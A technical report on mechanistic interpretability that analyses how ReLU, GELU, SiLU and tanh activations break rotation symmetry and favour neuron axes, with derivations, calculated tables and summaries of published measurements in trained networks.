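A neuron is called specialised if its input weights lie close to the plane spanned by one cluster's centre and predictive direction. The experiments measure the share of a specialised neuron's activation energy that comes from that cluster. Equal activity across the clusters would give a share of 0.04. The experiments cover ReLU, GELU and two gated layers, ReGLU (which applies ReLU to its gate) and SwiGLU (which applies SiLU).

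| Hidden layer | Active neurons | Specialised, % of active | Mean energy share from own cluster | Share above ½, % of specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 0.65 | 65.7 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 0.44 | 45.7 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 0.95 | 95.6 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 0.67 | 71.8 |

GELU's percentage of specialised neurons is high partly because it has fewer active neurons in total. The percentage corresponds to about 335 neurons, compared with about 610 for ReLU. A neuron counts as active if it belongs to the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the neurons' total importance to the output, so the percentages depend on how widely importance is spread across a network's neurons.

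The energy shares differ as one would expect from the shapes of the functions. A GELU neuron usually still responds slightly where a ReLU neuron outputs zero, and small responses to 24 other clusters add up. GELU's share of 0.44 means that the average energy in each other cluster is only about 5% of that in the neuron's own, compared with about 2% for ReLU and 0.2% for ReGLU. GELU neurons can therefore point in the right direction and still respond less selectively.

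The pattern persisted when Abedsoltan and colleagues used cluster centres and predictive directions that were neither perpendicular nor aligned with the input coordinates. But their "features" are whole planes, and a specialised neuron may combine a cluster's identity with the variable that matters inside it. The experiment therefore supports specialisation by cluster, which is a weaker result than one feature per neuron.

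Jermyn and colleagues also tried GELU in their feature-recovery network and again obtained highly monosemantic solutions, but the initial bias had to be chosen more carefully. With ReLU, any sufficiently negative bias worked. With GELU, the number of monosemantic neurons peaked sharply at a bias of about −1, slightly more negative than the input where GELU reaches its minimum. They weren't sure why that value was best, but a preferred value is unsurprising because rescaling the inputs changes the shape of GELU's response but not ReLU's. They recommended starting with small weights so that the pre-activations are small compared with the bias.

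## How strongly GELU and SiLU break rotation symmetry at each input scale

GELU has a smaller symmetry group than ReLU, but it is nearly linear close to zero, and applying the same linear function to every coordinate commutes with every rotation. So how strongly GELU and SiLU favour the neuron axes depends on the size of the pre-activations. We can calculate this dependence easily by splitting each function into a linear part and a remainder.

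### A linear part and an even part

Because ReLU, GELU and SiLU all satisfy σ(−z) = σ(z) − z, each is the sum of z/2 and an even part:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2

GELU(z) = z/2 + z·erf(z/√2)/2

SiLU(z) = z/2 + z·tanh(z/2)/2

Here erf is the error function. For positive z, erf(z/√2) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution lies between −z and z.

Write e(z) for the even part. Dividing its size by the size of the linear part shows how far each function is from a straight line at a given input:

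| Function | z = ±0.1 | z = ±1 | z = ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GELU | 8% | 68% | 99.7% |
| SiLU | 5% | 46% | 91% |

*Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) describes what this split allows when a layer has more neurons than it needs. Suppose two neurons have opposite input weights and biases, so that one receives z and the other −z. If their output weights are a and −a, the even parts cancel and the pair contributes the linear function az. If both output weights are a, the linear parts cancel and the pair contributes 2a·e(z). The first combination is the sign-pair repair that let a rotated code pass through ReLU, and it also works exactly for GELU and SiLU at every input scale.

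### What the catalogue of symmetries implies

Theiss and colleagues used this work to catalogue ways to change the weights of a network with one hidden layer without changing its function. With any activation function, one can reorder neurons, split one neuron into several copies, or add neurons whose contributions cancel. ReLU also allows positive rescaling, and all the even-linear functions allow a kind of sign flip if the leftover linear terms cancel across the layer.

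Their example is a tent-shaped function built from three ReLU neurons:

ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

Reversing the sign of all three inputs changes the output by −(x + 1) + 2x − (x − 1) = 0, so the reversed network computes the same tent. No reordering or positive rescaling turns one network into the other. The intertwiner group does not include this symmetry because its matrices must work for each neuron layer separately, whatever the output weights, while the cancellation depends on the weights 1, −2 and 1. The reversal also works with GELU or SiLU, because it requires only that σ(z) − σ(−z) = z.

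No operation in the catalogue rotates a neuron's input weights by an angle between 0° and 180°. Theiss and colleagues proved that if the neurons along some input direction make a net nonlinear contribution, every network these operations can reach has at least one neuron along that direction or its opposite. The length of that neuron's weight vector can vary if the activation is ReLU, but with GELU or SiLU its weights and bias are fixed up to a common sign.

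The remaining neurons can point in any direction as long as their contributions cancel, so two wide networks that compute the same function can have very different hidden activations. For ReLU-like functions, Theiss and colleagues showed that the range of possible similarities between a network's activations and a fixed reference grows with width, up to limits that don't depend on what the network computes. Choosing the network with the smallest sum of squared weights can remove the surplus neurons. The catalogue may be incomplete, since they do not claim that it contains every network with the same function.

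### Shrinking the inputs

As with leaky ReLU, the linear part commutes with every rotation R and drops out of the mismatch:

σ(Rz) − Rσ(z) = e(Rz) − Re(z).

Only the even part breaks the symmetry. For the 45° rotation used earlier, shrinking the pre-activations (3, −1) has quite different effects on the length of this mismatch:

| Pre-activations | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
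| (0.3, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| (0.03, −0.01) | 0.01 | 0.00022 | 0.00014 |

ReLU's mismatch is proportional to the input scale, because |cz|/2 = c|z|/2 for any positive c, so its size relative to the output stays constant. For GELU and SiLU, shrinking small inputs by a factor of 10 shrinks the mismatch by a factor of about 100.

The reason is that their even parts start with a square. Near zero, erf(z/√2) is about 2z/√(2π) and tanh(z/2) is about z/2, so

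GELU(z) ≈ z/2 + z²/√(2π),

SiLU(z) ≈ z/2 + z²/4.

At z = 0.1, GELU's linear part is 0.05 and its quadratic part only 0.004. If "near-linear" means that the even part is less than a tenth of the linear part, GELU is near-linear from about −0.13 to 0.13 and SiLU from about −0.20 to 0.20. ReLU has no such range around zero.

A small quadratic term is still available for computation. *Approximation Capabilities of Feedforward Neural Networks with GELU Activations* (2025) isolates it with two neurons, by shrinking the input x by a factor R and combining

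(R²/0.798)·(GELU(2x/R) − 2 GELU(x/R)) ≈ x².

GELU's second derivative at zero is 2/√(2π), or about 0.798. The linear terms cancel, and the approximation improves as R grows. With R = 10 and x = 1, the approximation gives 0.988. However, the output weights are about 125 and −251, so they would also magnify any noise in the two neurons. The same combination gives zero with ReLU, because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z).

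### Equivariance error for Gaussian inputs

The two-neuron example used one input and one rotation. To average over inputs and rotations, we assume that the pre-activations are independent across neurons and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. Hendrycks and Gimpel built GELU from the normal distribution because neuron inputs tend to follow one, especially with batch normalization, which standardises each neuron's input during training and so makes s equal to 1 before any learned rescaling.

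Under this assumption, the equivariance error (the mean squared mismatch divided by the mean squared output) has a simple form. Expanding the square in the numerator gives

E‖e(Rz)‖² + E‖e(z)‖² − 2E[e(Rz)·Re(z)].

The first two terms are equal, because rotating such a Gaussian vector leaves its distribution unchanged. The third is zero. Replacing R by −R leaves e(Rz) the same but reverses Re(z), and a random orthogonal matrix is as likely to be −R as R. The numerator is therefore 2E[e²] per neuron, and

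equivariance error = 2E[e²] / E[σ²].

The denominator also splits into two terms, E[σ²] = s²/4 + E[e²], because the product of z and e(z) changes sign with z and so averages to zero.

For ReLU, E[e²] is s²/4, which equals the linear contribution, and the error is 1 at every s. The average of z⁴ is 3s⁴, so at small s, E[e²] is about 3s⁴/(2π) for GELU and 3s⁴/16 for SiLU. Dividing by s²/4 and doubling gives an error of about 3.8s² for GELU and 1.5s² for SiLU.

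At larger s these approximations fail, but GELU has an exact formula:

E[e²] = (s²/2π)·[arcsin(s²/(1 + s²)) + 2s²/((1 + s²)√(1 + 2s²))].

At s = 1, the bracket is 0.524 + 0.577 = 1.101, so E[e²] is 0.175 and the error is 0.350/0.425 = 0.82. The errors in the table were calculated for this report, using this formula for GELU and numerical integration for SiLU, and were not measured in trained networks.

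| Function | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GELU | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| SiLU | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

GELU reaches half of ReLU's error at s = 0.5, and SiLU at about s = 0.8. Most of this gap is a difference in scale, since GELU is nearly SiLU shrunk by a factor of 1.7. SiLU's error at s = 1 nearly equals GELU's at s = 0.59. Both errors approach ReLU's as s grows. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that GELU approaches ReLU as the normal distribution in its definition narrows, and increasing s has the same effect, apart from an overall scale factor.

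ReLU's value of 1 depends on the inputs being centred, but not on their being Gaussian. Since a rotation preserves length, ‖e(Rz)‖² is ‖z‖²/4 for every z and every R, and the equivariance error of ReLU is always

½ × (mean squared length of the input) / (mean squared length of the output).

If ReLU lets through only 1% of the squared length, the error is 50, which fits the large values that Jeong and colleagues found. If every pre-activation is positive, the error is ½, even though ReLU changes nothing on those inputs. The error is positive because the measure also rotates the average pre-activation, which makes many coordinates negative. A real network could avoid this with new biases for the rotated code.

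### Removing the constant offset

The equivariance error also includes a mismatch that doesn't affect what the network can compute. The even parts of these three functions are never negative, so their average adds a constant to every neuron's output. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for this average. For centred inputs, it is s/√(2π) for ReLU and s²/√(2π(1 + s²)) for GELU, or 0.40 and 0.28 at s = 1. Rotating a vector of equal constants gives a different vector, which increases the equivariance error. But the next layer's bias can cancel any vector that is the same for every input, rotated or not.

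A fairer measure of departure from linearity therefore allows a constant. Fit the best straight line to the activation function over the distribution of its inputs, and ask what share of the output variance the line fails to explain. Belrose and Rigg apply this measure to whole networks. For Gaussian inputs, the slope of the best line is the average slope of the function. With mean zero, that is ½ for ReLU, GELU and SiLU, because the slope of an even function averages to zero. What the line misses is the variance of e, so the unexplained share is

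Var(e) / (s²/4 + Var(e)).

For ReLU, Var(e) is (1 − 2/π)s²/4, which gives 0.363/1.363, or about 27%, at every scale. The other values, also calculated here, are as follows:

| Variance that no straight line explains | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| GELU | 1.2% | 8.8% | 17% | 28% | 30% | 29% |
| SiLU | 0.5% | 4.0% | 9.1% | 20% | 28% | 29% |
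| tanh | 0.006% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 16% | 22% |

At s = 1, GELU is no closer to linear than ReLU is. Its equivariance error is lower there because its constant offset is smaller. From about s = 0.9 upwards, GELU's unexplained share is larger than ReLU's, and it peaks at about 30% near s = 1.7. GELU's even part stays close to zero for small inputs and approaches |z|/2 for large ones, so it varies more around its average than |z|/2 does, relative to the linear part.

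For small inputs, the unexplained share after removing the offset is about 1.3s² for GELU and 0.5s² for SiLU, so it still falls by a factor of 100 when s falls by a factor of 10. A linear map across neurons can't fit better than a separate line for each neuron, because the neurons' inputs are independent.

Most of the variance that a straight line misses is quadratic, even for ReLU. Replacing the best straight line with the best parabola cuts the unexplained share at s = 1 from 27% to 3.3% for ReLU and from 28% to 1.8% for GELU. Belrose and Rigg found something similar in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They fitted polynomials to its outputs, using artificial inputs with the same means and covariances as the digit classes. Between about 500 and 1,000 training steps, the linear fit began to worsen sharply while the quadratic fit hardly changed.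 At the end of training, the quadratic fit still explained over 95% of the variance. This suggests that ReLU's corner matters less on typical inputs than its shape would imply. It doesn't show how the hidden layer arranged its features, because the polynomials were fitted to the function from images to digit scores.

### Why tanh is different

The hyperbolic tangent is an odd function, so its even part is zero. Its expansion near zero is

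tanh(z) ≈ z − z³/3.

The expansion has no quadratic term, so the first term that breaks rotation symmetry is cubic. The slope of the best linear fit absorbs part of this cubic term. For Gaussian inputs, the rest has a variance of about 2s⁶/3, compared with about s² for the linear part. In a wide layer, the equivariance error is twice the unexplained share of the variance, or about 4s⁴/3 for small s, so reducing s by a factor of 10 reduces the error by a factor of 10,000.

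At s = 0.1, tanh has an equivariance error of about 0.00013, compared with 0.04 for GELU. At s = 1, the errors are 0.14 and 0.82. A small part of the gap comes from GELU's constant offset, which tanh doesn't have, but the unexplained shares in the table are also lower for tanh.

The order reverses for very large inputs. As s grows, tanh approaches a step from −1 to 1, and the share of its variance that a linear fit leaves unexplained approaches 1 − 2/π, or 36%, while ReLU's share stays at 27%.

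### Pre-activations that are not centred on zero

A bias shifts a neuron's pre-activation to a different part of its activation function. ReLU's scale-independence then holds only if the pre-activation's mean and standard deviation change by the same factor. A positive bias can make a GELU neuron nearly linear, as it can a ReLU neuron. For example, when the pre-activation has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, GELU's unexplained share is about 0.03%.

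A negative mean can make GELU strongly nonlinear even when the inputs vary little. GELU has its minimum near z = −0.75, where its slope is zero. By Belrose and Rigg's formula, the average slope is only 0.005 for inputs with mean −0.75 and standard deviation 0.1, so the output follows a shallow parabola. The best linear fit leaves about 98% of the output's variance unexplained. That variance is tiny, however, because the output has a standard deviation of about 0.003, compared with 0.05 when the same inputs are centred on zero. A ReLU neuron would output zero for the inputs centred on −0.75.

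To be in GELU's near-linear range, the pre-activations themselves, including the bias, must therefore lie between −0.13 and 0.13. It is not enough for them to vary only slightly.

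## Whether an almost linear activation still favours the neuron axes

GELU is nearly linear for inputs near zero, large positive inputs and large negative inputs. A layer operating in any of these ranges might be called almost linear, but the consequences for the neuron axes depend on the range.

GELU looks straight near zero because a short enough piece of any smooth curve does, but it bends more sharply there than anywhere else. Its second derivative is (2 − z²)φ(z), where φ is the standard normal density, and this is largest at z = 0, where it equals 0.798.

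GELU is nearly linear for inputs far from zero. Its slope is within about 0.01 of 1 above z = 3, and equally close to 0 below z = −3. In both ranges, its second derivative is at most 0.031 in magnitude.

### Straight lines with a switch between them

Suppose a layer's pre-activations are nearly always above 3 or below −3. Each neuron is then almost linear around every input, but the layer still behaves like ReLU. For example, the 45° rotation used earlier sends the pre-activations (9, −3) to (8.49, 4.24), which GELU leaves almost unchanged. Applying GELU first and then rotating gives (6.37, 6.36). The two results differ by a vector of length 3, although all four values passed to GELU lie where it is almost straight.

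Rotating before ReLU can give a different result from rotating after it because different inputs switch on different neurons. For a given input, ReLU keeps the coordinates of the neurons that are on and sets the rest to zero. This commutes with a rotation only if the rotation never mixes a kept coordinate with a zeroed one. If, for every pair of neurons, some input switches on one and not the other, then no rotation that mixes neurons commutes with ReLU on all inputs. A rotation can still mix neurons that stay on for every input, as happens in networks where positive biases keep neurons on.

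A researcher has to compare a layer's slopes across inputs to judge whether it is nearly linear, because even a strongly nonlinear layer can have tiny curvature around each input.

GELU is also much closer to a straight line for large inputs than near zero. *Approximation Capabilities of Feedforward Neural Networks with GELU Activations* gives two ways to copy a number x through GELU. The first shrinks x by a factor R, applies GELU near zero and magnifies the result. R has to grow like 1/δ to bring the error below δ. The second magnifies the inputs and subtracts one shifted GELU neuron from another, so that one neuron is fully on and the other fully off over the required range. For the same error, the magnification only has to grow like the square root of log(1/δ).

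### What the quadratic term leaves free

For small inputs, GELU(z) is approximately z/2 + 0.4z², and only the square can single out the neuron axes.

If a layer squares each coordinate of z and has one output with the same weight for every neuron, that output is proportional to z₁² + z₂² + …, the squared length of z. Rotating z doesn't change its length, so the output doesn't depend on the directions of the neuron axes, even though squaring acts on each coordinate separately.

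Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a network whose neurons square their inputs. The sum of the squares has to approximate a weighted sum of the squared features. For independent features, the average loss depends only on the lengths of the features' directions and the angles between them, so every rotation of a solution is equally good, even with weight decay.

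The same paper compares quadratic, ReLU and GELU networks and finds similar patterns in how features share the available dimensions. That comparison doesn't test alignment with the neuron axes, because a rotation doesn't change each feature's share of a dimension.

With GELU, the linear term removes some of this freedom. The single output now contains both the sum of the pre-activations and the sum of their squares, and a rotation has to preserve both. With two neurons, the only options are to leave them unchanged or swap them. With three, any rotation about the direction (1, 1, 1) works, and wider layers have more freedom. If another part of the network can supply a linear correction, every rotation works again.

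The next term in GELU's expansion does depend on the axes, because a sum of fourth powers changes under rotation. But at z = 0.1, this term is only about 0.17% of the size of the quadratic term.

Unequal output weights don't settle the matter. If neuron i has input weights wᵢ and output weight aᵢ, the quadratic part of the output is proportional to xᵀMx, where

M = a₁w₁w₁ᵀ + a₂w₂w₂ᵀ + …

Many different sets of neurons give the same matrix M. The product xy was an example, because it can be written as a difference of two squares in infinitely many ways.

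*Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies what one network can learn about another of the same design from examples of the second network's inputs and outputs. When the networks have one output, a quadratic activation and normally distributed hidden weights, the learner can recover M but not the individual neurons. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) attributes this to rotation symmetry.

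For activation functions with terms beyond the quadratic, Barbier and colleagues predict that the learner's neurons will line up with the original ones once there is enough data. In some of their experiments, however, the time the Adam training algorithm needed to reach such a solution grew exponentially with the number of inputs. So training may not find the neurons in a reasonable time, even when the function determines them.

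Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by not analysing individual neurons. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) studies layers that multiply two linear functions of the input elementwise. Its method is to choose an output direction, compute the corresponding matrix and find its eigenvectors. These are perpendicular to each other, depend on the function the layer computes, and needn't coincide with any neuron's weights.

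### Several outputs usually fix the neurons

With several outputs there is one matrix M for each output, and the same neurons have to produce all of them. Suppose a layer must output x₁² and x₂² separately, using two neurons that square their inputs. The aligned code does this directly. In the 45° code, z₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The sum of the two targets is still z₁² + z₂², but their difference is

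x₁² − x₂² = 2z₁z₂,

and no weighted sum of z₁² and z₂² equals this product. The rotated code can therefore supply the sum of the targets but not the two values separately.

The general result treats the matrices as layers of a three-dimensional array, or tensor, and asks whether the array has only one decomposition into contributions from single neurons. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, give a sufficient condition for networks without biases whose m hidden neurons raise their inputs to the power r. Let k₁ be the largest number such that any k₁ neurons have linearly independent input weights, and define k₂ in the same way for the output weights. If k₁ is at least 2, no neuron has all its output weights equal to zero, and

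r(k₁ − 1) ≥ 2m − k₂,

then the function determines every neuron, up to reordering and rescaling.

For squares, r is 2. If the input weights of all m neurons are linearly independent, then k₁ = m and the inequality reduces to k₂ ≥ 2. The neurons are then unique as long as no two of them have proportional output weights. With a single output, any two neurons have proportional output weights, so the condition fails.

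For typical weights, with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the inequality holds for up to 1,499 neurons. Usevich and colleagues note that uniqueness is impossible for squares when a layer with d inputs has more than d(d + 1)/2 neurons, or 500,500 in this case. A wider layer of 4,000 neurons falls between these two limits, so the inequality doesn't establish whether its neurons are unique.

The theorem also requires the two networks to compute exactly the same function. If a GELU layer's quadratic term contributes little to its output, a network with different neurons can compute nearly the same function, and training will favour neither strongly. Even when the theorem determines the neurons uniquely, they needn't represent single features. If the outputs are (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², the theorem places the neurons along the diagonals, so each one combines x₁ and x₂.

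### When storage favours a rotated code

A GELU layer that only stores features and receives small inputs can favour features that don't align with the neuron axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues described the opposite incentive, writing that in a privileged basis "there is an incentive for features to align with basis dimensions".

Let z be the vector of values to store, after any rotation. The layer scales z down by a small factor ε and applies GELU, and a linear readout multiplies the result by 2/ε to restore the original scale:

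(2/ε)·GELU(εzᵢ) ≈ zᵢ + 0.80εzᵢ².

The second term is the error. The readout then undoes the rotation, which doesn't change the error's length, so the total squared error is approximately

0.64ε²(z₁⁴ + z₂⁴ + …).

The error for a single neuron is a standard result. *Approximating smooth functions by deep neural networks with sigmoid activation function* (2020) gives a bound of this form for any activation function with a bounded second derivative. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) call a neuron used in this way a "copy gate" in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* The comparison of rotations that follows doesn't come from the literature.

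Rotations preserve the sum of squares but not the sum of fourth powers, which is smaller when the values are spread evenly. Suppose one feature is present at strength 1 and ε is 0.1. Its squared error is 0.0063 if it is stored on a single neuron, 0.0032 if it is spread equally over two neurons, and 0.0016 if it is spread equally over four.

The average over many inputs depends on how heavy the tails of the features' distribution are. Let n features be independent and symmetric around zero, with the same variance v. Let k be their kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by v². If the rotation R has entries Rᵢⱼ, the average sum of fourth powers is

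v²·(3n + (k − 3)S),

where S is the sum of all the Rᵢⱼ⁴. The aligned code has S = n, the largest possible value. A rotation that spreads every feature equally over all n neurons has S = 1, the smallest. The spread code is therefore better when k is above 3 and the aligned code when k is below 3. At exactly 3, the kurtosis of the normal distribution, the rotation makes no difference.

Sparse features have high kurtosis. By a formula from Scherlis and colleagues, a feature that is present with probability p and, when present, is uniformly distributed over a range centred on zero has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), which is above 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.05 the kurtosis is 36, and with eight features the spread code has about a fifth of the aligned code's error.

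The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The readout.** A better readout makes little difference if the features are symmetric. Adding an output bias removes the average error, but the threshold stays at k = 3, and changing the readout weights doesn't help to leading order.
- **The sign of the features.** For features that are never negative, the best linear readout can absorb most of the aligned code's error. With two features uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when present, the 45° code is then better only when p is below about 0.06. If the features can only be 0 or 1, the aligned code has no error at all.
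- **Hidden biases.** GELU's second derivative is zero at z = √2. If a bias moves the pre-activations there, the squared error at ε = 0.1 falls from 0.0063 to about 0.0000004. The remaining error still favours spreading, but it is negligible. As with ReLU, the bias raises the activity energy.
- **The input scale.** The formula assumes that the scaled pre-activations are small. At larger scales, GELU approaches ReLU and the earlier calculations apply.

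Even where the spread code has the lower error, the difference is small. At ε = 0.1, the aligned code's error is less than 1% of the signal's energy, whereas with the 45° code and the simple readout, ReLU removed half of a feature's energy in the worst case.

A network can reduce the error further by lowering ε, but the readout then multiplies any noise in the neurons by 2/ε. At the best compromise between noise and distortion, the error is proportional to the square root of the sum of fourth powers, so halving that sum by spreading the features reduces this error by about 29%.

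### The price of computing with small inputs

Storing features relies on GELU's linear part, and the quadratic term only adds error. But a layer that computes something nonlinear needs the quadratic term, which is small when the inputs are small. If the pre-activations have typical size s, the quadratic term is about 0.4s², so the output weights have to grow like 1/s² as s shrinks to produce a result of ordinary size. To copy a value, they only have to grow like 1/s.

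Lin and colleagues describe a circuit that shows the cost. Four neurons receive u + v, −u − v, u − v and v − u, and the output is

[σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(v − u)] / (4σ″(0)).

The constant and linear terms cancel, and the remaining squares combine to give approximately uv. To improve the approximation, multiply all the input weights by a small number λ and divide the output weights by λ². For GELU, computing 1 × 1 in this way gives the following results:

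| λ | Size of each output weight | Result for 1 × 1 | Typical output error if each neuron has noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.0006 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.94 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 0.993 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 3,133 | 0.9999 | 6.3 |

At λ = 0.01, the circuit is almost perfect in theory, but a little noise overwhelms the answer. Lin and colleagues note that gradient descent can't reach arbitrarily large weights, although scaling the inputs down by a factor of about 10 already gives a reasonable approximation.

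In the table's last two rows, reducing the error by a factor of 100 makes the output weights 100 times larger. In *On the approximation of functions by tanh neural networks* (2021), the weights of a shallow tanh network that multiplies two numbers also grow in inverse proportion to the permitted error.

Weight decay opposes this growth. The squared input weights of the four-neuron circuit add up to 8λ², and the squared output weights to 0.39/λ⁴. Their total is lowest at λ = 0.68, where it is about 5.5, compared with about 3,900 at λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.68 and u = v = 1, the largest pre-activation is 1.36, far outside the range of ±0.13 in which GELU is near-linear. The circuit then outputs 0.76 instead of the correct product, 1, so greater accuracy requires larger output weights or more neurons.

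This pressure doesn't apply to ReLU layers, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's output weight by 10 fully offsets dividing its input by 10, whether the neuron stores a value or computes with it.

Quadratic computation can still be useful to a network. Belrose and Rigg point to work that replaced the MLP blocks of transformers with purely quadratic functions, with no significant loss in performance. These layers multiply or square their inputs directly, so they don't have to extract a small quadratic term from a nearly linear function.

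In a GELU layer, noise and weight decay therefore push the neurons that compute towards larger inputs. There they switch on and off much like ReLU neurons, so a rotation changes the result. Neurons that mainly pass information along can stay near zero, where the choice of axes matters little and spreading sparse features across neurons may even work better.

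## Symmetry breaking measured in trained networks

How strongly GELU and SiLU favour the neuron axes depends on where the pre-activations lie, but published measurements give only partial information about their location. Researchers often standardise the values before describing them, which removes the mean and spread, or record activations only after the nonlinearity.

### Where pre-activations lie

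In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) come closest to counting negative pre-activations. They trained a gated language model of 1.5 billion parameters with SiLU and switched to ReLU for the last 5% of training. ReLU then returned zero for 79.9% of its inputs. In their plots, a model that kept SiLU throughout had fewer pre-activations below any given negative value, so at most roughly 80% of its pre-activations were negative. A model trained with ReLU from the start had 94.8% zeros, partly because many of its neurons had input weights close to zero and did nothing.

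The shape of the pre-activation distribution varies between blocks. *Sliding Networks* (2026) measures it in a GELU language model, across all 3,072 neurons in a block for one token at a time. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution, had a median of 0.51 across all blocks but lay between 29 and 79 in the first. A normal distribution is therefore a fair approximation in many blocks but a poor one in the first. *IGLU* (2026) finds lighter tails in transformers than in a ResNet, an image network.

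A single neuron's values can cluster around more than one level. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a neuron in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small whose outputs cluster around 0.3, with a second, smaller cluster above 1.5. The corresponding pre-activations are about 0.45 and above 1.6, so even the lower cluster lies outside GELU's near-linear range of ±0.13. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) plots a neuron in the GELU model Pythia 1.4B with most of its values near zero and several smaller peaks on the negative side. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) plots values before GELU, partly because strongly negative inputs would form a huge spike at zero after it.

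When a whole layer operates near zero, SiLU halves its input, so the output vector should point in the same direction as the input (a cosine of 1) and be half as long. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the cosine and length ratio for six models, and none matches these values. In LLaMA-2-7B the cosine is 0.97 but the length ratio is 0.81, while in Qwen2.5-1.5B they are 0.23 and 0.16. With ReLU the two numbers are always equal, and in Ministral-3-3B both are 0.79. However, these measurements cover only the first token of each text and, in each model, one unusual block that produces exceptionally large activations.

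### A model whose inputs would be too small

*nGPT* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer in which the hidden state and each neuron's input weights have length one. Without the correction its developers added, each input to SiLU would be the cosine of the angle between these two vectors. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/32, or about 0.03. At that scale SiLU(z) is almost exactly z/2, and the small-input formula gives an equivariance error of about 0.0015, compared with 0.59 for a standard deviation of 1.

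Loshchilov and colleagues therefore multiply these cosines by 32, the square root of the width here, which brings the variance back to 1. A learned factor for each neuron can adjust the scale further. In one experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, they started the learned factors at 1/32, which cancels the correction. The factors still averaged 0.03 at the end of training, yet the validation loss was only 0.92% higher than normal. When they let the factors change faster from the same starting point, the averages for the layer's two sets of factors rose to 0.25 and 0.40, and the increase in loss fell to 0.48%.

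The penalty is small partly because the layer is gated. Even if SiLU(v) is nearly v/2, multiplying it by the second pre-activation u gives roughly uv/2, which is nonlinear, so the layer keeps one of its two sources of privileged axes.

### Equivariance error on a network's own pre-activations

Jeong and colleagues measured the equivariance error directly in trained networks. Their main networks classify the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and have 16 layers of 256 neurons. Each layer computes

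hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + σ(Wₗhₗ),

without biases. The activations go straight into the running vector h, so the neuron axes are also the axes of h. In a transformer's MLP block, an output matrix separates the two.

They compare the error with an outcome called geometric continuity. For each weight matrix, they find the input direction that the matrix amplifies most. They then take the absolute value of the cosine between the directions for adjacent layers and average it over the network. Random directions would score about 0.05. A score near 1 means that successive layers respond most strongly to nearly the same direction, so they share a frame of reference. It does not mean that each neuron represents one feature, because the score would still be 1 if the shared direction mixed all 256 neurons.

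| Activation function | Equivariance error | Continuity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.257 | 90.9% |
| leaky ReLU, slope 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.265 | 93.2% |
| leaky ReLU, slope 0.7 | 0.066 | 0.194 | 96.5% |
| leaky ReLU, slope 0.5 | 0.271 | 0.532 | 97.1% |
| tanh | 0.635 | 0.846 | 97.0% |
| leaky ReLU, slope 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.810 | 97.3% |
| leaky ReLU, slope 0.1 | 8.76 | 0.911 | 97.0% |
| ReLU | 193 | 0.959 | 97.6% |
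| GELU | 206 | 0.964 | 97.5% |
| SiLU | 247 | 0.965 | 97.6% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs. Across the 12 nonlinear networks of this design that had no normalization, the rank correlation between error and continuity was 0.89. The leaky ReLU rows all have the same symmetry group, so the group can't account for the differences between them. Accuracy doesn't explain the pattern either, since tanh scores 0.846 and leaky ReLU with slope 0.7 scores 0.194, even though they classify almost equally well.

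The correlation drops to 0.62 when networks with normalization, linear networks and networks without the "hₗ +" term are included. Taking the absolute value of each coordinate gives an error of 2.02 but a continuity of only 0.498. Shrinking the inputs to tanh by a factor of 50 gives an error of just 0.12 and a continuity of 0.95, which Jeong and colleagues link to weight updates concentrated in a single direction.

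### Why the errors are in the hundreds

The calculated errors were at most 1 for centred normal inputs, but the trained networks have larger errors because their pre-activations are mostly negative. By the earlier formula for ReLU, an error of 193 means that only 0.26% of the squared length gets through. If every neuron's pre-activations followed the same normal distribution, their mean would be 1.8 standard deviations below zero and 96% of them would be negative. The model of Lomeli and colleagues suggests an upper limit of 80% negative, for which the same calculation gives an error of about 8.

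For GELU and SiLU, errors this large mean that most inputs lie well below zero, outside the near-linear range around it. The study's appendices contain little else about the size of the pre-activations. In an almost linear control network, the vectors had lengths between 5 and 41, or about 0.3 to 2.6 per neuron. In the tanh networks, 92–94% of the outputs were beyond ±0.95, which requires inputs beyond ±1.8.

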